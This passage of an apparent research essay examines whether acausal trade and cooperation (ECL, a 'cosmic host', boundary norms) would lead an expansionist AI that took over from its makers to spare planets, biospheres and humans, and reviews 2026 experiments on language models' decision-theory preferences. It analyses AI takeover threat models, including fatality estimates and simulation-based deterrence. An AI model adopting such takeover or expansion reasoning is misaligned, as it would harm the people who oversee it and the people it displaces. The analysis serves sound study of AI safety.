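This amounts to acausal trade between civilizations that succeed and AIs that take over from those that fail. The successful civilizations must compensate all the AIs, so the scheme depends on how common success is. If one civilization in a thousand succeeds, each must compensate 999 AIs. At ten planets per AI, that is about 10,000 planets, a tiny fraction of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Compensating each AI for a year's delay as well would still bring the total to only about 0.00002% of that region.

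Some sceptics suspect that success is much rarer among the civilizations most like ours. Our level of competence may already have largely settled the outcome, so that nearly all possible histories branching from the present end the same way. If only one in 2⁷⁵ ended well, there would be about 4 × 10²² failures for every success. Even if all 20 billion galaxies in the reachable region were large, they would contain only about 2 × 10²¹ stars, too few for the survivors to set aside one for each failure.

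Supporters answer that the civilizations making the offer don't have to be close relatives of ours. Any civilization that was once equally unsure of its prospects might join the insurance pool. The sceptics reply that a larger pool also has more failures to cover, and that its members probably fail for similar reasons. Covering those failures would take a lot of resources, but it would still be possible. One leading sceptic eventually accepted that an AI should take the simulators' offer if the simulations were convincing enough and it had no reason to think its goals differed from those the simulators would reward.

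It is less clear that successful civilizations would actually give up planets for this deal. People who fear for their families today may think it well worth giving up ten planets to save one, but their descendants, safe for a million years, may disagree, and people today cannot bind them. A total utilitarian would reject the deal from the start, because ten planets could support more happy people than one. The simulations might also create whole populations who suffer from wars and disease, unless the simulators could leave out consciousness without the AI noticing. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, the AI might kill billions of people while taking over if that made its victory more likely.

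The argument mainly concerns the planet where an AI begins. By the time the AI controls 1,000 galaxies, it will probably be confident that nobody is simulating all of them to test it. The argument would protect civilizations the AI meets later only if the AI committed itself while still unsure whether it was in a simulation, and promised to spare strangers as well as its makers.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if an AI with goals its makers never intended took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of complete extinction. It gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences, trade with aliens it meets, or acausal cooperation. The chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient falls to about 70% after allowing for AIs that are impatient, disorganized or competing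 with one another. These figures are guesses, and they don't show how much acausal cooperation contributes.

The reader who compared the AI to a shopper noted that an AI might also have slight preferences for changing the Earth, such as making it more beautiful or filling it with more intelligent life. If weak preferences can decide what happens to a planet, these could outweigh the preference for leaving it alone.

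### Biospheres without reflective minds

Settling a planet that has plants and animals, but nobody who can reason about distant agents, would kill the animals, wipe out their species and perhaps prevent a civilization from evolving later. People who care about animals, biodiversity or wilderness would count this as a loss, and so would people who want the universe to contain many independently evolved minds.

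"Intergalactic relations" offers little protection to a planet that has animals but no civilization. In its argument, a leader spares a primitive civilization because it expects stronger leaders to spare weaker reasoners, and no reasoner needs a rule protecting animals to be safe itself. Oesterheld also lets cooperators leave out those who don't cooperate, so the animals' interests would carry no weight of their own, and their survival would depend entirely on cooperators who value them.

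Some of those cooperators could get most of what they want from a good record of a biosphere. Genomes, specimens and detailed observations would preserve much of its scientific value and take up very little space. A record would be worth far less to cooperators who care about the animals themselves or want wild nature to continue.

Other cooperators may want the biosphere gone. Wild animals are among those suffering in the world of Oesterheld's art lover. Many species have far more young than can survive, so most of the animals born may soon die of hunger, disease or predation. If such lives usually contain more suffering than pleasure, preserving a biosphere means letting that suffering continue for hundreds of millions of years. The argument depends on which animals can suffer and how much, which is especially uncertain for small animals, the majority of those alive.

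Suppose cooperators with 5% of the weight value a wild biosphere as much as 100 star systems put to the best other use, while cooperators with another 10% think it is as bad as 60 such systems are good. The biosphere's score is 5 − 6 = −1, so under the compromise the AI should end the biosphere even if it has no use for the star. If the second group had only 5% of the weight, the score would be 5 − 3 = 2, and the AI would leave the biosphere alone because using the star system for something else would score only 1.

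A better policy might be to keep the biosphere but change it. The AI could prevent the worst diseases, limit births so that fewer animals starved, and preserve the species and landscapes. If this kept 80 of the 100 units that the first group values and reduced the harm from 60 to 15, the score under the original weights would be 4 − 1.5, or 2.5. But if the first group valued wildness above all and valued the managed version at only 20, the score would be 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, and the AI should again end the biosphere.

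How common each group is matters more here than how much the AI gives up by sparing the star system. Finnveden suggests that concern about suffering may be much more widespread than any detailed vision of a good future. If so, that would count against leaving nature as it is, and also against simply leaving a primitive civilization alone. An AI that can easily cure the inhabitants' diseases could do more for them by helping than by staying away, although its help might make it hard for them to develop in their own way.

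### Planets where life might begin

If the AI settles a lifeless planet, nobody dies, but any living things that would have evolved there will never exist. Population ethicists have long disagreed about whether this is a loss. On the total view, an additional happy life makes the world better, so its absence is a loss. On the narrowest person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Beings who never exist are not worse off, so on these views settlement harms nobody.

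The total view usually favours settling lifeless planets, even those where life could arise. An AI that gives weight to future happiness could use the star system to create flourishing minds directly instead of waiting for life to evolve. Suppose life would arise on one promising planet in a thousand. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if a planet where life did arise were more than 1,000 times as good as what the AI could create. That seems very unlikely, since a natural biosphere uses only a tiny fraction of its star's light and much of what evolves may feel nothing. So people who care about possible beings will generally want the AI to create new beings itself rather than leave planets for others that might evolve.

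Some people think there is no reason to create happy beings but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. They would see no loss if a planet stayed lifeless, and might want the AI to keep it that way, especially if they expect evolution to produce mostly suffering. They wouldn't necessarily want it settled, since the AI might create suffering there too.

The strongest support for sparing such planets therefore comes from people who value something other than welfare. They might want life to have many independent origins, or want to see what evolution produces without interference. Setting aside every promising planet in the example would use a tenth of the AI's resources, the equivalent of 100 of its 1,000 galaxies. But a million planets in each galaxy might satisfy most of these people, and would use only a hundred-thousandth of its resources. About 1,000 of those planets per galaxy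 would eventually develop life. As with a reserve of lifeless space, the AI would have to guard the planets for as long as the experiment lasted.

There is also an acausal argument for sparing these worlds. Every civilization that evolved on its own planet exists partly because nobody settled that planet first. Its predecessors could have prevented its existence, and it can never repay them. Oesterheld describes a similar relationship within a single life. A person's past self can help her future self but can't be helped in return. Even if she cares only about her present experiences, being kind to her future self may be evidence that her past self was kind to her.

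The analogy is weak for lifeless planets. A civilization already knows its own planet escaped settlement, so sparing another planet gives it no further evidence about that. An updateless civilization might still spare one if it valued its own existence and would have chosen such a policy before knowing whether it would exist. An updateless widget AI would care only about how many widgets the policy produced. It would lose widgets on every spared planet, and few of the species that might evolve there would ever make any.

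## Whether an expansionist AI would take part

Oesterheld names five conditions that an agent's values must meet before acausal cooperation can benefit them. The agent has to care about outcomes, including outcomes in places it can't reach. Others have to be able to find out what it values, and someone has to have the power to promote those values. Some compromise also has to leave the cooperators better off. A very capable AI could fail to meet any of these conditions, because intelligence doesn't guarantee them.

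### Goals that a stranger could serve

An AI that wants widgets to exist, no matter who makes them, cares about an outcome. But training could instead leave an AI with something more like a rule, such as "turn the matter you find into widgets". That AI might fill just as many galaxies, but nothing a distant civilization did would help it follow its rule. Systems that learn from rewards for their own behaviour could plausibly end up this way. However, AIs are usually expected to expand because resources help with almost any outcome they might want. An AI that expands for that reason meets the first condition, while one that expands out of trained habit may not.

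The condition about distant places is harder to meet. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose preference is "I want high reward". If every existing superintelligence had that preference, adding another would do them little good, because each one's "I" refers only to itself. They would rather have a newcomer that wanted *them* to get high reward. An AI that wanted high reward for itself might still seize 1,000 galaxies to protect that reward from interference, but nobody beyond its reach could add to the reward, so it would have no motive to compromise.

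Nobody knows whether an AI's goals are more likely to cover distant places, as taking part requires, or only its own region. Developers train AIs only on tasks close to home, which is a reason to expect most to have the narrower kind of goal. But a goal that doesn't mention location is simpler than one limited to a region, and training that never tests the difference could produce either.

The third condition, knowable values, raises the problem of fragility again, this time for strangers who try to serve the AI. If its training left it wanting widgets of some very odd design, a civilization that had to guess the design would probably get it wrong. But strangers could inform their guesses by studying how civilizations build AIs and which goals tend to result. Bostrom even allows that almost all failed attempts to give an AI its intended goals might go wrong in the same direction, across many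 civilizations. Goals of that kind would be among the easiest to predict. He offers this only as a possibility, on the grounds that nobody understands the mechanisms well.

An AI with 1,000 galaxies has the power to help others, and under ECL the ones it helps don't have to help it in return. Oesterheld's "donation circle" shows how this differs from ordinary reciprocity. Six players sit in a ring, and each can either give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself. Ordinary reciprocity could work only over many rounds, because a player's giving benefits her only after every other player has responded by giving in turn, and a single player who gives nothing can prevent that. If the players' decisions match, one round is enough, because each can expect $5 from giving and $2 from taking.

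The AI also couldn't profit by pretending to cooperate. In ordinary cooperation, an agent can sometimes keep its resources while appearing generous. In acausal cooperation, nobody is watching, and an AI that kept all its galaxies would have evidence that others were keeping theirs.

The last condition is that the AI gains from compromise, which is hard for an AI with a single linear value to meet. It gains only if regions differ in which goods they are best suited to producing, if other agents have satiable values, or if it also values some consensus good.

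### Whose decisions resemble the AI's

Meeting all five conditions is not enough unless the AI's choice is evidence about agents with other values. A sceptic could argue that the choice is evidence only about near-copies, which probably want widgets too, so the AI would have no need to compromise with them.

Oesterheld replies that decision theories, at least as people now conceive of them, fit a very wide range of minds. Two agents can both follow evidential decision theory and want completely different things. This reply is persuasive about the central step of the argument, which hardly involves values, but less persuasive about everything around it, such as how an agent estimates probabilities or when it stops deliberating. Oesterheld grants that he can't settle the matter without an agreed formal theory.

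He does address a related worry, that an AI relying on weak correlations would be gambling on tiny probabilities. Someone who draws a million balls, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, will almost certainly get about 1,000 blue ones. Similarly, if the AI's choice has a slight effect on each of a vast number of agents, it will almost certainly affect some of them. But this assumes that the draws are independent. If the AI gives only a 1% chance to the whole idea that its choice is evidence about strangers, that doubt applies to all the agents at once, so a larger population doesn't make the gamble any safer.

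Finnveden thinks a human's decisions are less likely to be evidence about distant AIs with unintended goals than about distant aliens, because AI minds probably differ more from ours. For the same reason, an AI's decisions would be less likely to be evidence about ours, so it might cooperate mainly with other AIs. Oesterheld leaves open whether cooperators would cluster in this way.

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suspects that most of the agents that might deal with one another acausally are AIs created by accident. If AIs also correlate mainly with other AIs, the compromise could consist largely of exchanges between AIs that want widgets, staples or other things nobody intended them to want, and it could give little weight to what evolved beings want.

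But evolved beings that succeeded in building an AI with the goals they intended would probably leave these decisions to that AI. The comparison would then be between two superintelligences with different goals, and there is less reason to think that they reason differently. Finnveden's doubt therefore applies mostly to civilizations that have no such AI, including ours.

### Agents who do the opposite

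Correlations can also be negative. If some agents were less likely to cooperate when the AI did, giving up galaxies would mean fewer widgets elsewhere as well as at home.

Oesterheld uses a simple case to test whether agents' choices about acausal cooperation could be negatively correlated. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of the agents who have considered acausal cooperation choose it, then learns that one agent picked at random does. They would naturally raise their estimate slightly. If the correlation were negative, they would have to lower it, which seems strange unless they know something peculiar about that agent.

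There is also a mathematical limit. Score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and measure how two agents' choices vary together by their covariance, which can't exceed 1/4. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so three agents can't all oppose one another. For *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs is at least

−1 / (4(*n* − 1)).

In a group of a million, the average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −1/4 and could reach almost 250,000. An agent unsure of the sign has far more potential influence if the correlations are positive, so it has some reason to act as if they are. Oesterheld notes that the details depend on how likely one thinks each pattern of covariances is. The limit also applies to the average agent, and an expansionist AI would be far from average if most civilizations had learned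 to distrust whatever such an AI would do.

Oesterheld explains why an AI could not exploit negative correlation by rewriting itself to do the opposite of everyone else, so that it defected while the others cooperated. The rewritten AI would have to cooperate whenever the others defected. And if their choices matched its own before the change, its decision to rewrite itself would be evidence that they were rewriting themselves too.

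### Learning too much

Like the players on the donation ladder, an AI that learned too much about the others could lose its reason to cooperate. The loss can be gradual. Suppose the AI starts with no idea what proportion of similar agents cooperate and treats every proportion as equally likely. It regards its own decision as one more sample from the group. If it cooperates, it should put the chance that another agent cooperates at 2/3, and if it defects, at 1/3. Once it has seen how *n* others decided, the difference between the two estimates is

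1 / (*n* + 3).

At first, the share of other agents the AI expects to cooperate is 33 percentage points higher if it cooperates than if it doesn't. The difference falls to 7.7 points after it has observed ten decisions and to a tenth of a point after 1,000. Across a billion agents whose decisions the AI hasn't seen, a tenth of a point is still a million additional cooperators. But if the AI has learned mostly about agents with other goals and little about other widget-maximizers, its choice will be much stronger evidence about the widget-maximizers, which makes compromise less attractive.

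Self-knowledge can have the same effect. If you know that a sprinkler has been watering the lawn, wet grass is no evidence of rain. An AI that can read its own code might trace its inclination to cooperate to some accident of its training. Its cooperation would then be little evidence about how minds without that accident behave.

Oesterheld's remedy is for agents to become updateless before they encounter such information, so it helps only an AI that does this in time. Finnveden adds that researchers don't yet have a formalized decision theory that information can't harm. He suggests it might be good to prevent early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and humans are more competent.

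### The cosmic host

Bostrom describes how the AI might find a compromise already in place, rather than having to work one out for itself. He calls the most powerful agents in existence the "cosmic host", which might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms.

The host could use the regions it controls to influence what happens elsewhere. Suppose some of its members would make widgets in their own galaxies if they predicted that the AI would spare inhabited planets. If the AI predicted this, it would have a reason to spare those planets. This is acausal trade, but the AI would be following a general rule and wouldn't need to bargain separately with each member.

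Bostrom expects a "good cosmic citizen" to have some resources for its own purposes and some say over the norms, but it would not get to decide how much. He lists several ways of counting votes, including one vote per civilization and one per joule of free energy. An AI with 1,000 galaxies would have almost no influence under the first rule and a great deal under the second, but on Bostrom's view it shouldn't insist on the rule it prefers.

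His most relevant claim is that the host probably cares less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. Cooperativeness depends partly on the AI's decision theory and partly on how easily resources satisfy its goals. This fits how compromise works, since AIs that maximize the same compromise utility function use identical galaxies in the same way, whatever their own goals. No amount of resources satisfies a linear expansionist AI, so it does poorly on the second factor, and only its decision theory could make up for that.

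Bostrom allows for an exception. If AIs with unintended goals nearly all share the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, the host might welcome one more, however many resources it wanted. If their goals compete, the host might prefer that humans succeed in giving AI the goals they intend.

Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms where it is prudent. To follow them for moral reasons, they may need moral motives of their own. Some of the prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, for instance about being in a simulation, and a better-informed agent might no longer be uncertain. The cosmic host may also be divided. Bostrom's range of possibilities includes members who work against one another, in which case there might be no shared norms for an AI to follow.

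### Norms about boundaries

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* derives norms differently. Critch thinks that civilizations would do better to write arguments or proofs about each other than to simulate each other, as they do in the familiar account of acausal trade. If civilization A simulates B while B simulates A, the simulation never ends, but a proof can refer to itself without running forever.

He cites a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* stand for "we all cooperate", and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Suppose the agents' design makes this statement provable:

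□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

In words, they cooperate if there is a proof that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring cooperation about. It then follows that they do cooperate:

1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. Anyone with a proof of *x* can therefore construct a proof of □*x* → *x*. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By the agents' design, □(□*x* → *x*) leads to *x*. Combining this with step 2 gives □*x* → *x*.
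4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*) is true.
5. By the agents' design again, *x* is true.

Each agent has to know that the others have this design, but none has to simulate another. A widget AI would need to have the design already or rebuild itself to adopt it.

Critch also thinks that one-to-one deals are inefficient. He argues that a civilization should instead ask what the whole society of distant civilizations would value or tolerate, and he considers moral philosophy the closest thing humans have to this. The norms he suggests might be widely shared are mostly about respecting boundaries, from cell membranes to national borders, and crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

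Such norms would restrict an expansionist AI much less than a compromise utility function would. They would give it a reason to stay off inhabited planets and out of a neighbour's territory. But an empty galaxy has nobody whose consent the AI would need, so the AI could turn all its uninhabited galaxies into widgets without breaking any norm about boundaries.

One reader asked why civilizations wouldn't simply merge their utility functions. Critch answered that they would first have to decide whether to merge, with whom, and whether to add their utilities or multiply them, as the Nash bargaining solution does with gains. A partner might also have exaggerated its preferences to get more out of the merger. He therefore considers boundaries more basic than any shared utility function. Another reader doubted that the result would be normal if civilizations spent most of their resources on acausal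 dealings.

Critch strongly suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AI technologies to discover and obey them automatically. He points out that humans don't reliably follow them either. Bostrom is more optimistic that superintelligences would understand the reasons for cosmic norms. A superintelligence could probably understand both arguments, but it would obey the norms only if the arguments gave it a reason to, given its own goals.

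### Threats and hasty commitments

An AI that gives weight to other agents' values also gives others more ways to threaten it. Suppose someone threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the AI hands over the use of ten galaxies. An AI that wants only widgets would ignore the threat. But if the AI has joined a compromise that counts that much suffering as a loss of 50 units and values the ten galaxies at 10 units, giving in seems to save 40 units. The civilizations that hate suffering might have been safer if the AI had never taken their values into account, because nobody would have gained by making the threat.

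Whether a threat is worth making depends on the chance *p* that the AI will give in. If the threatener would gain ten units from success and lose half a unit by carrying out the threat after a refusal, it gains on average when

10*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*),

or whenever *p* is above about 5%. An AI that almost always refused could therefore still attract threats. One that certainly refused would attract none from agents who predicted it correctly, but it would have to keep refusing even if somebody miscalculated and the suffering was real.

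Threatening an agent is pointless unless one can predict its response, so threats require a model of the target. Cooperation that relies only on correlation offers much less opportunity for threats. An AI that made threats would also have evidence that similar agents were threatening things it cared about. The danger of threats grows when the AI studies unfamiliar agents in detail, which it might do to serve them better.

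Critch thinks that people dwell too much on worst-case trades and that careful reasoning shows fears of powerful hazards in this area to be unfounded. This is less reassuring if an AI reasons carelessly. One of his readers worries that ruinous bargains could happen in the years before superintelligence, because humanity is building minds it doesn't understand before any norms can protect it.

Finnveden mentions another danger, that people might make unwise commitments because they think they are in a commitment race. In such a race, each side tries to bind itself to a demand first, so that the other has to accommodate it. Suppose two AIs could gain 100 units from a compromise, and each can bind itself either to demand 80 or to settle for 20. If both demand 80, they reach no deal and get nothing. If they choose independently, neither can do better by changing its strategy when each has a three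 in four chance of demanding 80. They then fail to reach a deal 56% of the time, and each expects only 20 units, compared with 50 from an equal split.

Correlation between the AIs' choices helps here, because if each expects the other to choose as it does, demanding 80 gets it nothing and the equal split is clearly better. But distant AIs can't see who committed first. Each can only settle its own policy before it thinks about the other's, and that rewards thinking less. An AI that follows the advice to become updateless early runs a similar risk, because it could permanently bind itself to weights or demands it hadn't thought through.

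A failed bargain does limited damage because both AIs can still fill their own galaxies with what they want, but carrying out a threat can leave the universe worse than if nobody had known about acausal cooperation.

### Whether language models understand the argument

Nobody can watch an expansionist AI make these choices, but researchers have asked language models related questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a test about decisions in which someone has predicted the agent's behaviour or the agent is dealing with near-copies of itself. The test has 407 questions with correct answers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models can therefore follow this kind of reasoning, at least when the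 problem is short and clearly stated.

Another 130 questions ask what the model favours and have no correct answers. One topic is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible prize. A reliable predictor has put a larger prize in the box only if it expected you to leave the visible one behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

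More capable models tend to favour the evidential answers. The correlation between skill and this preference is 0.8 across all developers' models, 0.97 for Anthropic's alone and 0.55 for OpenAI's. One explanation is that better reasoners find the evidential view more convincing, which would make a superintelligence more likely to join a compromise. But newer models may simply have been trained on more text by people who hold that view, or may be giving answers they predict their developers will like. The preference also depends on the wording. Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but only the closed one when told to ignore what philosophers think.

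Training can instead push models toward defection. Researchers trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on a game between identical copies. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. The training compared each attempt with other attempts by the same model. Whatever proportion of them cooperated, a defecting attempt scored about one point more than a cooperating one, so training reinforced defection even though universal cooperation would have scored higher than universal defection.

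After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers switched from purely evidential to purely causal, and two switched the other way. The researchers designed the setting to produce this effect with little compute, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. But an AI that learned mainly by competing with others could come to reject acausal cooperation even though it understood the argument for it.

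### What the models do in games

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models cooperate with others like themselves. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten runs of each case, and were told how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt included no similarity information, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

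Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mainly cited their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players. When they cooperated, it was mostly because they expected to do better by it, which would also have to be a widget AI's reason for cooperating.

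Other results are less encouraging. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so they were reacting to the number without good evidence of a correlation. Cooperation also became very difficult with more than two players, which is the case that matters for distant civilizations.

A theorem in the same paper suggests one reason for the difficulty. Suppose *n* players are in equilibrium, and each believes that any other player would copy its change of strategy with probability *b*. Compared with the best strategy they could all have adopted together, each loses at most

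*R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. With *b* at 99%, two players can lose at most 1% of that range. With 1,000 players the limit is practically the whole range, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Cooperation may still be worthwhile in such a group, especially if each cooperator benefits everyone else, as in Hofstadter's game.

### Constitutions for a superintelligence

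An exploratory study from March 2026 came closer to addressing what an AI would do with real power. It used language models, mostly Claude, to write constitutions for a superintelligence that took ECL and the cosmic host seriously. The models started from 37 clauses based on Anthropic's early published principles for Claude. Six simulated delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed changes to every clause, and a final step combined the results. The versions included one with 90% credence in the cosmic host and one with 10%.

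Various models then read a constitution and responded to 30 scenarios inspired by science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each, they chose between promoting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Most tests ran three times.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host's norms first 18% of the time, and the Claude Opus and GPT models did so 11% of the time or less. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10% version lowered it by 15. Claude Opus 4.6's figure changed by three points under the 90% version. Each of the 30 scenarios accounts for 3.3 points, so Gemini changed its choice in about five scenarios and Opus in about one.

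Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, with a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only the reasoning about policies that similar agents would share. The author took this as a sign that the model was responding to the decision theory. But that constitution also lacked the 90% version's rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. In a scenario with trillions of suffering simulated minds, the rule led several models to abandon the host's norms. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3, argued that nobody would trust a cooperator who accepted such suffering as a side effect.

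The author is cautious about these results because the runs were few, language models had written both the scenarios and the constitutions, and it was hard to tell whether the models were reasoning or matching familiar phrases. One open model, OLMo, moved towards the host's norms while its answers to Newcomb-like problems became more causal. If acausal reasoning had persuaded it, one would expect those answers to become less causal. Instructions in a prompt may also affect a model less than training would, and the companies have since replaced several of these models.

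In one of the study's long conversations, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the cosmic host, and the copy instructed to be sympathetic had given up by about the 24th turn. Both Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro argued against aggressive expansion into space. This is weak evidence about an expansionist AI, because developers trained these models to be cautious assistants, and an AI that had already taken 1,000 galaxies would clearly have turned out differently.

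Answers to prompts can show that a model understands the case for acausal cooperation and how its stated views shift with wording or training, but they can't show whether a future AI's goal will extend to places it can never reach, which matters as much as its decision theory. The models also gave up nothing by cooperating in a hypothetical game, because they had no use for the points, whereas a widget AI would lose a widget-unit with every galaxy it gave away. A more informative experiment would first train a model to want something, then test whether it gave some of it up for similar agents it would never hear from.
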